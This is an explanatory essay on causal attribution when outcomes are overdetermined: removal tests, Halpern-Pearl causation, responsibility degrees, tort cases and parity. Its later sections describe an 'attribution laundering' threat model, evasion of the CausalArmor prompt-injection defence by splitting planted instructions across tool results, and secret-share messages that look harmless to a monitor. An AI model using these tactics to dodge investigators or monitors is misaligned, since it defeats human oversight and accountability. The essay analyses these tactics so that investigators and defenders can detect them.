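# Spreading causal responsibility across many parts: what removal tests and attribution methods can still detect

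## What it means for one part to be responsible

Causal attribution means finding out which parts of a system caused a particular outcome. Accident investigators do this, as do courts in negligence cases and developers who want to know why an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) issued a refund it should have refused. Most of them rely on asking whether the outcome would still have happened without a given part. This works well when the outcome depended on one part, but poorly when many parts acted and the outcome depended on no single one of them. The latter happens unintentionally in most large systems, and a system that expects an investigation could also arrange it deliberately.

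Suppose five controllers share one valve, which opens when at least three of them signal "open". One day all five signal, the valve opens, and the release injures people. If an investigator repeats the day with any one controller switched off, four signals remain and the valve still opens. With any two switched off, three signals remain and it opens again. All fifteen of these trials, five with one controller off and ten with two off, end in the same harm. The valve stays shut only if at least three controllers are off, and any three will do. Someone who tests the controllers only singly or in pairs will therefore find that no controller made a difference, and will be unable to explain the injuries.

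### The removal test

A part is any unit that an investigator can remove or inspect, such as a controller, an AI agent, a program, a message or a person. In the removal test, which lawyers call the but-for test, the investigator asks whether the outcome would still have happened without one part. If it would not have, the part passes the test and counts as a cause. The test concerns what caused a particular event (the faulty brakes behind a given crash), rather than what tends to cause events of that kind (smoking and lung cancer). Halpern (2015) calls the cause of a particular event an actual cause in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

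"Had one part been absent" leaves a good deal open, since a world without controller 1 could differ from the real one in any number of other ways. A structural causal model pins the phrase down. The model has variables, which stand for the things that could have gone differently, and equations, which give the value of each variable from the values of those it depends on. For the valve, let C₁ to C₅ stand for the controllers, each worth 1 if it signals "open" and 0 if it does not. Let V be 1 if the valve is open and H be 1 if harm follows. Then:

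V = 1 if C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ ≥ 3, and otherwise V = 0

H = V

For now, the model leaves out whatever makes the controllers signal. To intervene on a variable, the investigator replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting C₁ to 0 gives a sum of 4, so V and H stay at 1, and controller 1 fails the test. The equations run in only one direction, so forcing the valve open with a wrench sets V to 1 but doesn't change any controller's signal.

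The same problem arises outside machines. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a candidate who wins a vote 11–0, where no single voter's support was needed. It introduces structural models with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. An eyewitness would report the same events whether one cause was enough or both were needed. If either was enough, the variable for the fire takes the larger of the two input values, and removing the match changes nothing. If the wood was so wet that it needed both, the variable takes the smaller value, and removing the match saves the forest.

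A log of five signals, an open valve and an injury is equally consistent with a valve that needs three signals to open and one that needs all five. If the valve needs all five, each controller alone could have prevented the injury. The verdict on every controller therefore depends on the threshold, which the log does not contain.

The verdict also depends on what the investigator counts as a part. Halpern accepts that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one, and regards this as a merit because it moves the dispute to whether the model fits the world. Suppose an investigator draws the five controllers as one box marked "control system". Switching off the box shuts the valve, so the box passes the removal test. This drawing is as accurate as one that shows the controllers separately, but it gives no reason to suspect controller 1 more than controller 2, and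 a repair crew or a court may need to tell them apart.

### Observing a part and changing it

Investigators usually start with records rather than the equations, and records support a different sort of inference. In an example from *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021), a low barometer reading is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather.

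The valve shows how far apart observing and changing can come. Suppose the controllers have no judgement of their own and all obey a single instruction, which arrives on one day in ten. Over a thousand days controller 1 signals "open" on a hundred, and the valve opens on the same hundred. Now someone forces controller 1 to signal every day. The valve still opens on a hundred days, because on the other nine hundred it receives one signal where it needs three. Forcing controller 1 to stay silent gives a hundred again. Causal theorists write the act of forcing as "do". If p is the chance that the instruction arrives, then

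Pr(V = 1 | C₁ = 1) = 1, while Pr(V = 1 | do(C₁ = 1)) = p.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof with the same two values for a simpler case, in which the suspected part has no link to the outcome except a shared cause.

In the record, every controller appears responsible because its signal predicts the harm perfectly, but the removal test suggests that none of them is. Neither result identifies the instruction as a cause. Removing the instruction would, because without it no controller signals and the valve stays shut, but the investigator must first have thought of the instruction as a part.

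Much of the work on AI agent failures relies on records alone. In the common set-up described in *DoVer* (2025), the task is to read the log of a failed session and name the earliest single agent and single step responsible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a label based on reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They illustrate the problem by measuring how the malicious content behind unsafe actions reached the agent in ActBench, a safety collection of 24,000 agent runs. Responses from services carried that content in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but services also carried it in 225 (84.6%) of the 266 task pairs that the researchers could classify. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02,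 so the data could not show whether services were more or less dangerous than local files.

Even when one step is to blame, it is often not the conspicuous one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to pay a refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call only carries out the decision made one step earlier. In the baseline results for Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for finding the responsible step, language models that judged transcripts found the right step about 14% of the time. Shah instead re-runs the agent from each step, resampling that step's decision, and measures whether the outcome changes.

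Some newer test sets do rely on changes that were actually run. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by planting one error in a successful run and kept only if the outcome flipped to failure. Every failure therefore has a known cause, but it also has a single decisive step, so the set cannot include cases like the five-controller accident. A method could score perfectly on this benchmark and still be no use for the valve case.

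### What happened, what caused it, who is answerable

In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for recording and investigating groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that an investigation must answer: what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. They argue that current practice conflates these questions. For the valve, a trustworthy log of signals and times shows what happened, but finding the cause requires interventions. Deciding who is answerable requires a different kind of evidence: who owned the controllers, what duties those owners had and what they could have foreseen.

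A log can look complete and still show only who executed a step, not who initiated it. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A hands a task to agent B. B invokes a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the software picked the add-on while running.

On answerability, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, from legal liability and from moral responsibility. The distinctions go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the employer has to pay for the losses without having been anywhere near the wheel. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause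 harm and can have tasks, but cannot be legally or morally responsible for anything. If the controllers are AI agents, then, the search for someone answerable has to end with a principal: the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. (Software can also have other software as its principal, in which case the search continues upward.)

Causation and accountability are distinct, but Porter and colleagues make causal responsibility a necessary condition of both liability and moral responsibility. The removal test therefore matters outside engineering. If a court accepted no other test of causation, the owner of all five controllers would have a defence after fifteen trials in which removal had no effect, before anyone had asked about duties or negligence. Porter and colleagues avoid that result by adopting a looser condition, under which a cause need only be a necessary element of some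 set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

Another approach is to consider which parts are controlled together. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three factories on three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes within its reach, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. They define an agent as responsible if, at some point before the harm, it had a strategy that would have kept all the fish alive whatever the others did. The removal test instead takes the others' actual conduct as given. When the factories choose simultaneously, none of them has such a strategy, so fish can die with nobody responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. If the factories choose in turn and one company controls the second and third, that company can always send its two loads to the two lakes the first factory didn't use,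 so it is responsible whenever fish die. If the company controls the first and second factories instead, the gap remains.

Under this definition, a principal must control at least three of the five controllers to be able to keep the valve shut whatever the others do. Ownership records may therefore answer a question that testing the controllers one or two at a time left open.

### Attribution laundering

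A system with five controllers and a threshold of three may simply be well engineered, since designers add spare parts so that the system does not depend on any one of them. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives a small example from the checking of computer systems. The rule is that every request must eventually receive a grant. The system issues three grants after one request, so deleting any one of them leaves the rule satisfied. Division of labour is just as ordinary. For example, a user asks an agent, the agent calls a tool, the tool calls a service, and each does part of the job.

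Ordinary redundancy defeats the removal test by accident, and an investigator can often ask the designers how it works. An adversarial system that expects an investigation can choose its structure to defeat the test and can also shape the evidence. Sardianos and colleagues call such a system an anticipating agent. It takes into account that someone is monitoring it and will later reconstruct what it did, and it may leave innocent-sounding explanations of its conduct. They regard attribution laundering as its most effective strategy. In this strategy, the agent spreads an act over interchangeable parts until no single part passes the removal test.

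They introduced the term "attribution laundering" in this sense in August 2026. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) had used the same term that April for something unrelated, a chatbot that does the thinking and then credits the user with the idea. A more similar idea is the "agency laundering" that Rubel, Castro and Pham describe in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. For example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee certain to agree, then hides their own role by telling objectors that the committee decided. The removal test would easily establish the chair's responsibility if, without the chair, there would have been no such committee and no such decision. In attribution laundering, the removal test doesn't identify any part as responsible.

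Sardianos and colleagues derive the strategy from a threat model and do not report a case of an AI system using it. They also concede that redundancy built for reliability is "laundering-shaped by construction". An investigator who finds that no controller passes the removal test therefore knows how the system is arranged but not yet why. Evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere, such as who chose the number of controllers and what they knew about the valve at the time.

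Surplus signals are only one way to open the valve without any controller standing out. The valve might open when exactly one of two controllers signals, in which case a log of either controller alone can show no relation to the valve. It might have ten thousand controllers, each of which turns it very slightly. The job might be split up, with one controller reading the pressure, another working out the timing and another sending the command, so that none does enough of the task to look dangerous. Or the influence might run through a channel (any route by which a system affects the world) that includes a person. In that case, no controller signals the valve, but one advises a human operator, who opens it by hand.

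## Redundant causes: why removing one part may change nothing

When all five controllers signalled, the valve needed only three of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are present and fewer than all of them would have been enough. The removal test can also fail on this valve in another way. Suppose controllers 1, 2 and 3 signal "open" and controller 5 is out of service. Controller 4 is silent, but it will signal if any of the first three doesn't. The valve opens after receiving exactly three signals. This is preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

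An investigator who switches off controller 1 sees the valve open on both days. The results separate only when more controllers go off together.

| Controllers switched off | All five signal | Controller 4 in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 signals, opens | 3 signals, opens |
| 1 | 4 signals, opens | 3 signals, opens |
| 1 and 2 | 3 signals, opens | 2 signals, stays shut |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 signals, stays shut | 1 signal, stays shut |

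The removal test also fails for different reasons in the two cases. When all five controllers signalled, the four signals that remained after a removal were part of the accident. When controller 4 was in reserve, it signalled only because the investigator switched something off, so its signal was not part of the accident. Repeating the trial with controller 4 kept silent, as it was in the accident, may therefore fix the test in the backup case.

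### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built this remedy into a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. Let X be the suspected cause, which can be one variable or several taken together, and let x be its actual value. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both really happened.
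2. There is a set W of other variables, and a different value x′ for X, such that the outcome does not happen when X takes the value x′ and every variable in W keeps the value it actually had.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

W is the witness set. If it is empty, the second condition is the ordinary removal test, so any single part that passes that test is also a cause under this definition. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

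For the backup case, the model needs an equation for controller 4:

C₄ = 1 if C₁ + C₂ + C₃ < 3, and otherwise C₄ = 0

Controller 4 was actually silent, so we can put it in the witness set and hold it at 0. If we then set C₁ to 0, the signals add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and the valve stays shut. Controller 1 is therefore a cause, and the same calculation shows that controllers 2 and 3 are causes too. Controller 4 is not a cause, since the valve opens whether it signals or not. Controllers 1 and 2 are not a joint cause, even though switching both off kept the valve shut, because each is already a cause on its own.

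This works only if the model includes what the backup actually did. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, the throws play identical roles. Halpern therefore adds a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of witness set makes Billy's throw a cause. For the valve, the investigator needs to know that controller 4 sent nothing, which a log that only lists it as "enabled" does not show.

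When all five controllers signal, holding some of them at their actual values does not help, because that value is "open". Silencing any three keeps the valve shut and silencing fewer does not, so every set of three is a cause, with an empty witness set. Controller 1 belongs to six of the ten such sets. The third condition excludes sets of four or five. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause" and thinks that when people ordinarily speak of causes, they often mean parts in this sense. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect the definition to prevention by showing that a set of agents causes an outcome exactly when the set had a strategy to avert that outcome while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. Any three controllers had such a strategy, but no two did.

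The definition depends heavily on the choice of variables, as Halpern shows with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause alone, but the two together are. Suppose the model also has a variable for "match without lightning", and the fire starts if there is lightning or if that variable is 1. The fire starts in exactly the same circumstances as before, but the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that whoever adds the variable is asking specifically whether lightning was responsible. An investigator who takes the variables from a system's own logs has not chosen to ask that question, and should check whether the logs record two symmetric parts differently.

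Holding things fixed can also identify a cause that nobody would accept. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The drinker survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though it neutralised a danger it had created. Halpern proposes ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what really happened. But a working backup that fails to step in is not very normal either, so a strict version of this rule could also rule out the argument against controller 1.

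Orders create a further difficulty. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a counterexample by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the gang to join in killing someone. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause, because the leader's shot would have killed the victim even if every follower had held fire. The valve case avoids this problem because a shared instruction to the five controllers cannot open the valve without them. The instruction is a cause, but each set of three controllers is still a cause too.

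### Degree of responsibility

Ten overlapping sets of three do not tell an investigator how much any one controller mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, had proposed a grade for this before the 2015 revision. They worked with the 2001 definition, which lets the analyst change what other parts did as well as hold it fixed, and which therefore counts each of the five controllers as a cause. The degree of responsibility of a part is

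1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the part decisive. Take controller 1 on the day when all five signalled. With one other controller silent, four signals remain and controller 1 still makes no difference. With two others silent, exactly three remain, and the valve now depends on controller 1. So k = 2, and its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The other four controllers get 1/3 by the same reasoning.

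If n controllers signal and the valve needs t of them, then k = n − t. Spare parts lower every part's degree of responsibility, but never to zero. If the valve had needed all five controllers, each would have had degree 1. If ten had signalled and the valve still needed three, each would have had 1/8. Likewise, each voter has degree 1/6 in an 11–0 election and 1/501 in a 1001–0 one, and each of the three redundant grants in Chockler's example has 1/3.

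The grades need not add up to 1. Five controllers at 1/3 each total 5/3, and dividing a fixed total among them would require a Shapley value. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, which would give each controller 1/4. In experiments, people have assigned responsibility roughly in line with the formula, although later work suggests that they also consider how many different ways a part could become decisive.

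How the analyst groups the parts matters more than the exact formula. In an example from Halpern, two voters both back the winner, one with a block of eight votes and the other with a block of three. If the blocks cannot be split, the larger voter has degree 1 and the smaller has 0. If the larger voter could have split the block, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand. Similarly, if one switch operates controllers 1, 2 and 3, that switch has degree 1 and controllers 4 and 5 have 0. An investigator who learns that several accounts or devices move together should recompute the degrees, treating them as one part.

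Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what someone believed. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible beforehand. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the owner of controller 1 thought it equally likely that two of the other four controllers would signal, which would make controller 1 decisive, or that all four would. The owner's degree of blame is then (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, twice the degree of responsibility. Halpern notes that, for legal purposes, the relevant beliefs may be those the person ought to have had.

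### The NESS test and the two fires

Lawyers dealt with redundant causes long before computer scientists did. Their best-developed answer is the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which Hart and Honoré first described and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked out in detail. As Halpern states it, an event was a cause if it belonged to a set of events that all occurred and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The signals of controllers 1, 2 and 3 form such a set. Without controller 1, only two signals remain, which are too few, so controller 1 passes the test. All five controllers pass by the same reasoning. Porter and colleagues' looser condition for causal responsibility has the same form.

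The standard legal example is a pair of fires that merge. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (Minnesota, 1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that joined another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), the railway failed the but-for test because the other fire would have done all the damage, yet the law treated it as a cause. But H2O's open casebook entry, *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Maire Railway Company*, notes that the trial left it unclear whether the railway's fire, the other fires or some combination burned the property.

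The facts were clearer in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (1927). A fire from a locomotive and another of unknown origin merged before reaching the plaintiff's property, and either alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railroad liable for the entire loss. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the injured person would bear the loss. It made an exception for a fire that joins one of natural origin, such as lightning, or one so much larger that it absorbs the first, but the railroad had to prove that the exception applied.

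American law has since moved away from the exception for natural causes. Sebok (2024) reads section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 2010 summary of the law on accidental harm, as following *Anderson* whether the competing cause was wrongful or innocent. This would matter for the valve if some controllers signalled because of a malfunction and others by design. The departure from the but-for test remains narrow, though. Garmisa (2021) reports that the same *Restatement* dropped the vaguer "substantial factor" test of its 1939 and 1965 versions, and that the highest court of Massachusetts now prefers the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

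Either fire was enough on its own, but no single controller was. *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case about insurance for business losses in the COVID-19 pandemic, gives another example of this harder situation, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No individual was necessary or sufficient, but the court still thought it right to call each person's part a cause. If the bus needed fourteen people, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the twenty a degree of responsibility of 1/7.

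The NESS test handles backups less well. Halpern discusses Wright's example, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to form a sufficient set for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the two events guarantee her death anyway, because either she is alive at that point and the poison kills her, or she is already dead. The same argument applies to controller 4, the backup. Signals from controllers 2 and 3 guarantee an open valve whatever controller 1 does, but only if the backup is armed. So on a loose reading of "sufficient", the test counts controller 4 as a cause even though it never sent a signal.

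The 2015 definition avoids this result because its equations specify what follows from what. But it has a weakness in cases of unequal contributions, where the NESS test can count more causes. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. Only the first defendant's discharge passes the removal test, and it is also the only cause under the 2015 definition. Under Wright's test, the second defendant's discharge can also be a cause if four of the first defendant's units can be treated as an event, since 4 + 13 units are enough to cause injury and 4 are not. Halpern thinks that this should depend on whether the first defendant could have discharged a smaller amount or could only discharge all 15 units or none.

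### Redundancy without an adversary

Biologists have used removal tests on baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes. Under ordinary laboratory conditions, deleting any one of about 1,000 of them kills the cell, while deleting any other single gene leaves it alive. *A Global Genetic Interaction Network Maps a Wiring Diagram of Cellular Function* (Costanzo et al., 2016) describes more than 23 million double mutants and reports about 550,000 negative interactions, meaning pairs of genes whose joint loss harmed growth more than the two separate losses predicted. Most of these pairs are not simply backups for each other, and many double mutants grow poorly rather than die. But testing genes one at a time would have missed all of these effects.

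Language models can compensate for a missing part during a single computation. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer (a stage at which the model combines information from different words) and found that a later layer changed its output to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without randomly disabling parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, which are smaller components, from models of several families and sizes running on ordinary text. Later parts again compensated, but incompletely, and the amount varied so much between prompts that they sometimes overcompensated. A plain removal test therefore understates what a head did, by an amount that is hard to predict. Like controller 4, the later parts act differently after the removal than in the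 original run, so holding them at their originally recorded outputs exposes the missing head's direct contribution.

A measure of responsibility in traffic fails in the other way, through overdetermination. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, score how far one road user restricts another:

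responsibility = (room if the first had moved as expected − actual room) / (room if the first had moved as expected)

"Room" is the range of accelerations that the other agent can choose without a collision. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian 30% fewer safe options, the robot scores 0.3. But if two agents both accelerate towards a stationary agent between them, the one in the middle has no safe option left. If either of the two had stayed put, the other would still have hit it, so the room is zero either way and both score zero. George and colleagues report this. They designed the measure for individuals and recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases.

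### CausalArmor: removing one piece of context at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply the removal test to AI agents while they work. They want to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, an email or another document, and an agent that reads it does something the user never asked for. When the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or writing a file, the system separates the agent's context into the user's request and the result of each earlier tool call. It removes these pieces one by one and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

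Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Here Y is the proposed action, C the full context and X the piece removed. The system divides each score by the length of the action's text and flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request. An adjustable margin makes this rule stricter or looser. A language model then strips instructions out of the flagged text, and the system blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading it. The agent then chooses again. A smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the probabilities because providers of commercial models often do not release them.

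CausalArmor works well on existing tests. AgentDojo is a benchmark with 629 injection tasks in settings such as banking and travel. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded 32.47% of the time without a defence and 0.62% with CausalArmor. PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, did about as well at 0.63%, so CausalArmor's main advantage over it is speed. With no attack under way, the agent took 1.30 times as long with CausalArmor as it did undefended, and 2.44 times as long with PromptArmor. On DoomArena, where a second language model follows the conversation and adapts its attack, CausalArmor cut the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. The defence also makes agents somewhat less useful. When nobody attacked it, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 89.44% of AgentDojo's tasks without CausalArmor and 82.47% with it.

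All of this assumes that one piece of the context dominates the decision. Suppose two tool results contain the same planted instruction and either is enough. The agent takes the harmful action with probability 0.90 when both are present, 0.88 when one is, and 0.001 when neither is. Removing either copy gives a score of log(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02, while removing both gives log(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8. The comparison with the user's request offers some protection. Kim and colleagues find that the request's score often falls to nearly zero during a successful attack, and then even 0.02 is enough to flag both copies. But if the request scores 0.1, the system flags neither.

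Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal attacker could spread influence so thinly that no piece crosses the threshold. They think this is hard in ordinary language, because even an attack prepared over several turns usually needs one decisive command, which they call a causal bottleneck. The multi-turn attacks they examined had one. But each of their three attack templates puts the complete malicious goal in one block of text, so the low success rates are little evidence of how well attacks with evenly divided influence would work.

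Their mathematical guarantee has the same gap. It limits the chance of a harmful action over T steps, with m harmful actions available, to

T × m × e^−(β + γ)

where β measures how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action once the flagged text is gone, and γ is the extra preference that the cleaning adds. Both must be positive. If a second copy of the instruction escapes flagging, it is still in the context when the agent chooses again, and nothing ensures that β is positive. Raising the margin helps, since at the extreme the system cleans every tool result and no longer depends on finding a dominant one, but it then gives up the speed that set it apart from PromptArmor. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of pieces instead. In the example with two copies, removing the pair would be enough, although the number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the context.

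## Dependence that appears only when parts are combined

When five controllers all signal and three would have been enough, the removal test fails, but the log still shows that each one sent an instruction to open the valve. In other arrangements, such as parity, the simplest example, a single part's behaviour is statistically unrelated to the outcome, and the dependence appears only when an investigator looks at several parts together.

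### Parity

Suppose three controllers each signal on half of all days, at random and independently, and the valve opens on days when an odd number of them signal. Write X₁, X₂ and X₃ for the controllers and Y for the valve:

Y = 1 if X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is odd, and otherwise Y = 0

The eight possible days are equally likely.

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y | Y if X₁ is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
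| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The valve opens on four of the eight days. Controller 1 signals on four days, and the valve opens on two of those. Controllers 1 and 2 both signal on two days, and the valve opens on one of those. The proportion is also one half for every other choice of one or two controllers, so Y is independent of any one or two of them, even though all three together determine it.

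Experimenting on one controller doesn't help if the investigator averages the results. If controller 1 has to signal every day, the valve opens whenever the other two agree, which happens half the time. If controller 1 has to stay silent, the valve opens whenever the other two differ, which also happens half the time. So

Pr(Y = 1 | do(X₁ = 1)) − Pr(Y = 1 | do(X₁ = 0)) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

Flipping controller 1 changes what the valve does on all eight days. The flip opens the valve on four days and shuts it on the other four, so the effects average to zero. An average-effect test detects nothing, however many days it covers. Replay, which re-runs one recorded day with one event changed, identifies all three controllers.

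The investigator has to switch silent controllers on as well as signalling ones off. On a day when controller 2 alone signalled, switching off controller 1 changes nothing because it was already silent. But if controller 1 had signalled too, the valve would have stayed shut. Halpern's definition allows any alternative value for a suspected cause, so it also counts controller 1's silence as a cause of the valve opening.

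Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, use a noisier version in which the outcome follows the parity rule nine times in ten. The outcome is still independent of any one or two bits. If each re-run draws new noise, replay still detects the dependence, though less clearly. Flipping one bit then changes the outcome 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 18% when the case is re-run unchanged.

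Parity hides a part only if the other parts are evenly balanced. Take a valve that opens when exactly one of two controllers signals. Suppose the controllers signal independently, controller 1 on half of the days and controller 2 on three quarters of them. The valve then opens on a quarter of the days when controller 1 signals and on three quarters of the days when it doesn't, so controller 1 is clearly correlated with the valve. Controller 2 still shows no correlation, because controller 1 signals on exactly half of the days.

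Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues (2022), in *Shaking the causal tree*, build these proportions into a system with a third part that can produce the outcome alone. The second part's relation to the outcome stays at zero when the third part acts at any rate below 100%. They argue from this that such hidden dependence is not rare. But their example still requires the first part to be exactly fair, which is easy to arrange deliberately but unlikely to happen by chance.

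### Splitting a secret into shares

Parity can also split a secret. If Y is a secret bit, each of the three controllers holds a piece of it, and any two pieces reveal nothing about Y. Recovering Y takes all three, so changing any one piece changes the recovered bit. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a scheme with spare pieces, where any three pieces are enough to recover the secret because three points determine a quadratic curve but two do not.

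Suppose the valve opens only if it can work out the code 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two random numbers from 0 to 6, say 2 and 2, and forms

q(x) = 5 + 2x + 2x² (mod 7).

The code is q(0). Controller 1 receives q(1), controller 2 receives q(2), and so on. For example, q(3) = 5 + 6 + 18 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 1. The five shares are 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2.

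Any three shares recover the code. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of controllers 1, 2 and 3, the formula is

code = 3s₁ − 3s₂ + s₃ = 6 − 9 + 1 = −2 = 5 (mod 7).

Someone who knows only s₁ and s₂ can reduce this to s₃ − 3. The missing share, s₃, could be any number from 0 to 6, and each value gives a different code, so all seven codes remain as likely as they were before. A real scheme would use a very large prime instead of 7 so that a guess would almost certainly fail.

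If all five controllers send their shares, removing shares has the same effect as removing signals from the original valve with five signals. The valve still opens if any two are lost and stays shut if any three are lost. But the messages are now meaningless numbers instead of instructions to open, so a monitor that reads them singly or in pairs would find nothing suspicious.

| Test | Parity of three controllers | Five shares, three needed |
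|---|---|---|
| Compare one or two parts' records with the outcome | Fails: the third part still decides | Fails: two shares fit every code |
| Force one part and average over many days | Fails: opposite effects cancel | Fails: spare shares make up the loss |
| Change one part in the recorded case | Works | Fails: spare shares make up the loss |
| Read three parts' records together | Works | Works: three shares give the code |
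| Remove three parts together in the recorded case | Works | Works: two shares are too few |

The spare shares are evidence that the five messages have a common origin. The shares of controllers 1, 2 and 3 determine the curve, which gives 3 for controller 4 and 2 for controller 5. Unrelated random numbers would match both values only once in 49 times, and practically never with a large prime. An investigator who collects all five messages and thinks of fitting a quadratic can therefore show the common origin, which leads to whoever dealt the shares. Without the dealer there would have been no shares, so the dealer passes the removal test that every controller fails.

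### Faithfulness

An investigator who has a long log but cannot intervene may use causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring which variables act on which. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) describes the two assumptions these methods usually make. Under the causal Markov condition, two variables that are separated in the true causal graph are independent in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that two variables that are independent in the data are separated in the true graph. Parity violates faithfulness because each controller acts on the valve but is independent of it in the data. An investigator who assumes faithfulness and compares each controller with the valve separately will find no relation and wrongly conclude that none of the three acts on it.

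Canceling effects can also hide a dependence. In Hesslow's 1976 example, birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself can cause thrombosis. If the two effects are equal, women on the pill get thrombosis as often as other women. Comparing women with the same pregnancy status reveals the pill's direct effect. But a graph in which the pill and thrombosis both influence pregnancy fits the same records, so the data alone can't show which graph is correct.

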